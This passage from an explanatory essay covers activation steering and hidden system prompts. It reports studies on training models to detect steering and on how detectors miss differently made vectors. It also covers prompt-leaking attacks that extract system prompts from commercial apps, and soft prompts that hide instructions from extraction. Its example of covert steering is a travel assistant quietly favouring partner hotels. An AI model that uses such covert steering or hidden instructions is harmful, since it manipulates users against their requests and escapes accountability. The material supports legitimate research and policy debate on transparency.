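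Training makes models much better at detecting steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (*Steering Awareness*, 2025) fine-tuned seven models to report steering and tested them on 121 new concepts. Detection rates rose from 0–8% to 43–96%, with no false alarms on unsteered inputs. But the trained models mostly recognised vectors that pointed in similar directions to the training vectors. In Gemma-2-9B, detection fell to 1% for vectors made by a different method, even at the same length. A provider could therefore steer in ways that such a detector misses.

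A user with black-box access can't do this training, and it has serious drawbacks. Gemma's accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, though a slightly weaker version of the training change raised it to 33.2% without reducing detection. Detection also didn't help the models resist steering. In all five models tested on factual questions, steering towards a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after training. This was partly because the untrained models more often produced nonsense under strong steering, which didn't count as the wrong answer.

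### Undoing steering with text

Models sometimes recover from steering on their own. McKenzie and colleagues asked models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of body positions, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again with a much better answer. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in 3.8% of its replies, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models.

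Telling the model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised this to 14.8%. Any user could type that instruction, but most replies still went uncorrected. The model also seems to notice the problem largely by reading its own text, since an unsteered model given an off-topic opening restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time. If steering only made a travel assistant slightly favour one hotel chain, the text might contain nothing odd to notice.

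Users can also push back with examples. In the earlier illustration of the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, steering against a persona at strength 3 would raise the number of examples needed for even odds from 16 to 100. But the formula fails under strong steering, so more examples might not help at all.

In Bo and colleagues' user study, the version of the chatbot set by paired choices wrongly favored budget gifts for one participant, who had to ask repeatedly for luxury ones. Among users of that version, steering strength had almost no correlation (0.04) with the preferences in the replies, apparently because people corrected bad settings with text.

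However, these users knew about the steering. The researchers had also chosen Gemma-2-9B because, of the five models they had tested, it was the only one whose steered replies changed significantly when the prompt stated a cost preference. A user's ability to correct steering may therefore depend on which model the provider chooses.

### Replacing a system prompt with a soft prompt

Providers can hide their instructions in a written system prompt, without steering, but these prompts are easy to extract. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms, and more than 80% on each platform revealed their system prompts. About half of the leaked prompts included an instruction to keep the prompt secret.

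Pape and colleagues replaced the system prompt with a soft prompt. They started with random vectors and trained them so that Llama-3.1-8B would respond to 640 sample requests as it would with the original text. This was an attempt at approximate functional equivalence. They then used eight measures of similarity to compare replies to new requests with replies generated with the original prompt. On BLEU, which measures overlapping words and phrases, replies to one set of questions scored 18 with no system prompt and 40 with the soft prompt. Two sets of replies generated with the original prompt scored 37 against each other.

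These scores may make the soft prompt look better than it is, because Pape and colleagues recorded the best value each measure reached at any point in training. They also tried replacing the system prompt with a different string of real tokens, which worked less well and revealed some of the original prompt's meaning. For example, the replacement for "Reply with a pirate accent" was mostly gibberish but included "Speak pirate tone".

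They tried to extract the instructions with 105 queries. When the system prompt was the pirate instruction in plain text, an average of 27 queries recovered at least 90% of it. None recovered any of the soft prompts. An attacker who obtained the vectors could do slightly better, since a search over real tokens found fragments such as "pirate accent" but no coherent instruction. Anyone chatting with the model can still guess the pirate instruction from its replies, so the method is better at hiding rules whose effects are subtle or rare.

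Yang and colleagues later tested the method on 50 more realistic system prompts, with 200 attacks per model. On a scale from 1 (least leakage) to 10, it scored about 1.1 in two Llama models, compared with 5.4 to 7.1 for defences written into the prompt. But its replies scored only 4.3 and 5.3 out of 10 for quality, compared with 7.1 to 7.6. Yang and colleagues suggest that a limited set of sample requests can't cover everything a complex system prompt does. The soft prompt hid the wording well but was a much poorer substitute for realistic instructions than Pape and colleagues' results suggested.

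Better attacks may still appear. *DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) recovered 73.5% of the tokens hidden by another scheme, ObfusLM, up from 26.2% for the best earlier attack. The newer attack may not work against Pape and colleagues' method, because they train new vectors from a random start, whereas ObfusLM disguises the representation of existing text.

### Instructions that people can read and dispute

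Suppose a travel assistant's system prompt includes an instruction to recommend partner hotels first. If the text leaks or a regulator obtains it, people can quote it and argue about whether it is fair. A steering vector with the same effect is a list of thousands of numbers, and people can learn what it does only by testing it.

Detecting steering from a model's replies alone is slow. If steering raises the share of replies that recommend a partner hotel from 50% to 55%, an investigator needs about 1,600 replies with steering and 1,600 without for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Users normally can't make this comparison because they have no access to an unsteered version.

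The advantage of text is limited, though, because most users never see the system prompt and a model may not follow it. A provider that obfuscates a prompt also still has the original wording and could disclose it, but someone would then have to check that the soft prompt carries out those instructions. Reading the tokens nearest to the soft prompt wouldn't be enough, since they can form an unrelated instruction. For a steering vector, the closest thing to an original text is a record of the contrast prompts or training examples, the layer, the strength and the test results.

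### Who should hold which control

There is evidence that steering can enforce a preference that a written rule fails to enforce, that it can override a user's explicit request, and that asking the model is an unreliable way to find out whether it is being steered. This evidence doesn't determine who should be allowed to steer. A vector that stops a model from helping with weapons and one that promotes a sponsor could work in the same way, so any objection has to be about their purpose and whether the people affected agreed to it.

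There are reasonable arguments for some secrecy. Yang and colleagues found that a few leaked prompts contained rules for blocking attacks, and knowing those rules would help attackers get around them. But several participants in Bo and colleagues' study wanted to be able to see and change what the chatbot had inferred about them. As a compromise, providers could disclose when they steer, why, and what side effects they have measured, without publishing the vector. They could also let users switch off any steering used only to personalise replies. Whether that gives users enough control is a value judgement, and it depends on how much we trust providers to describe their vectors accurately.
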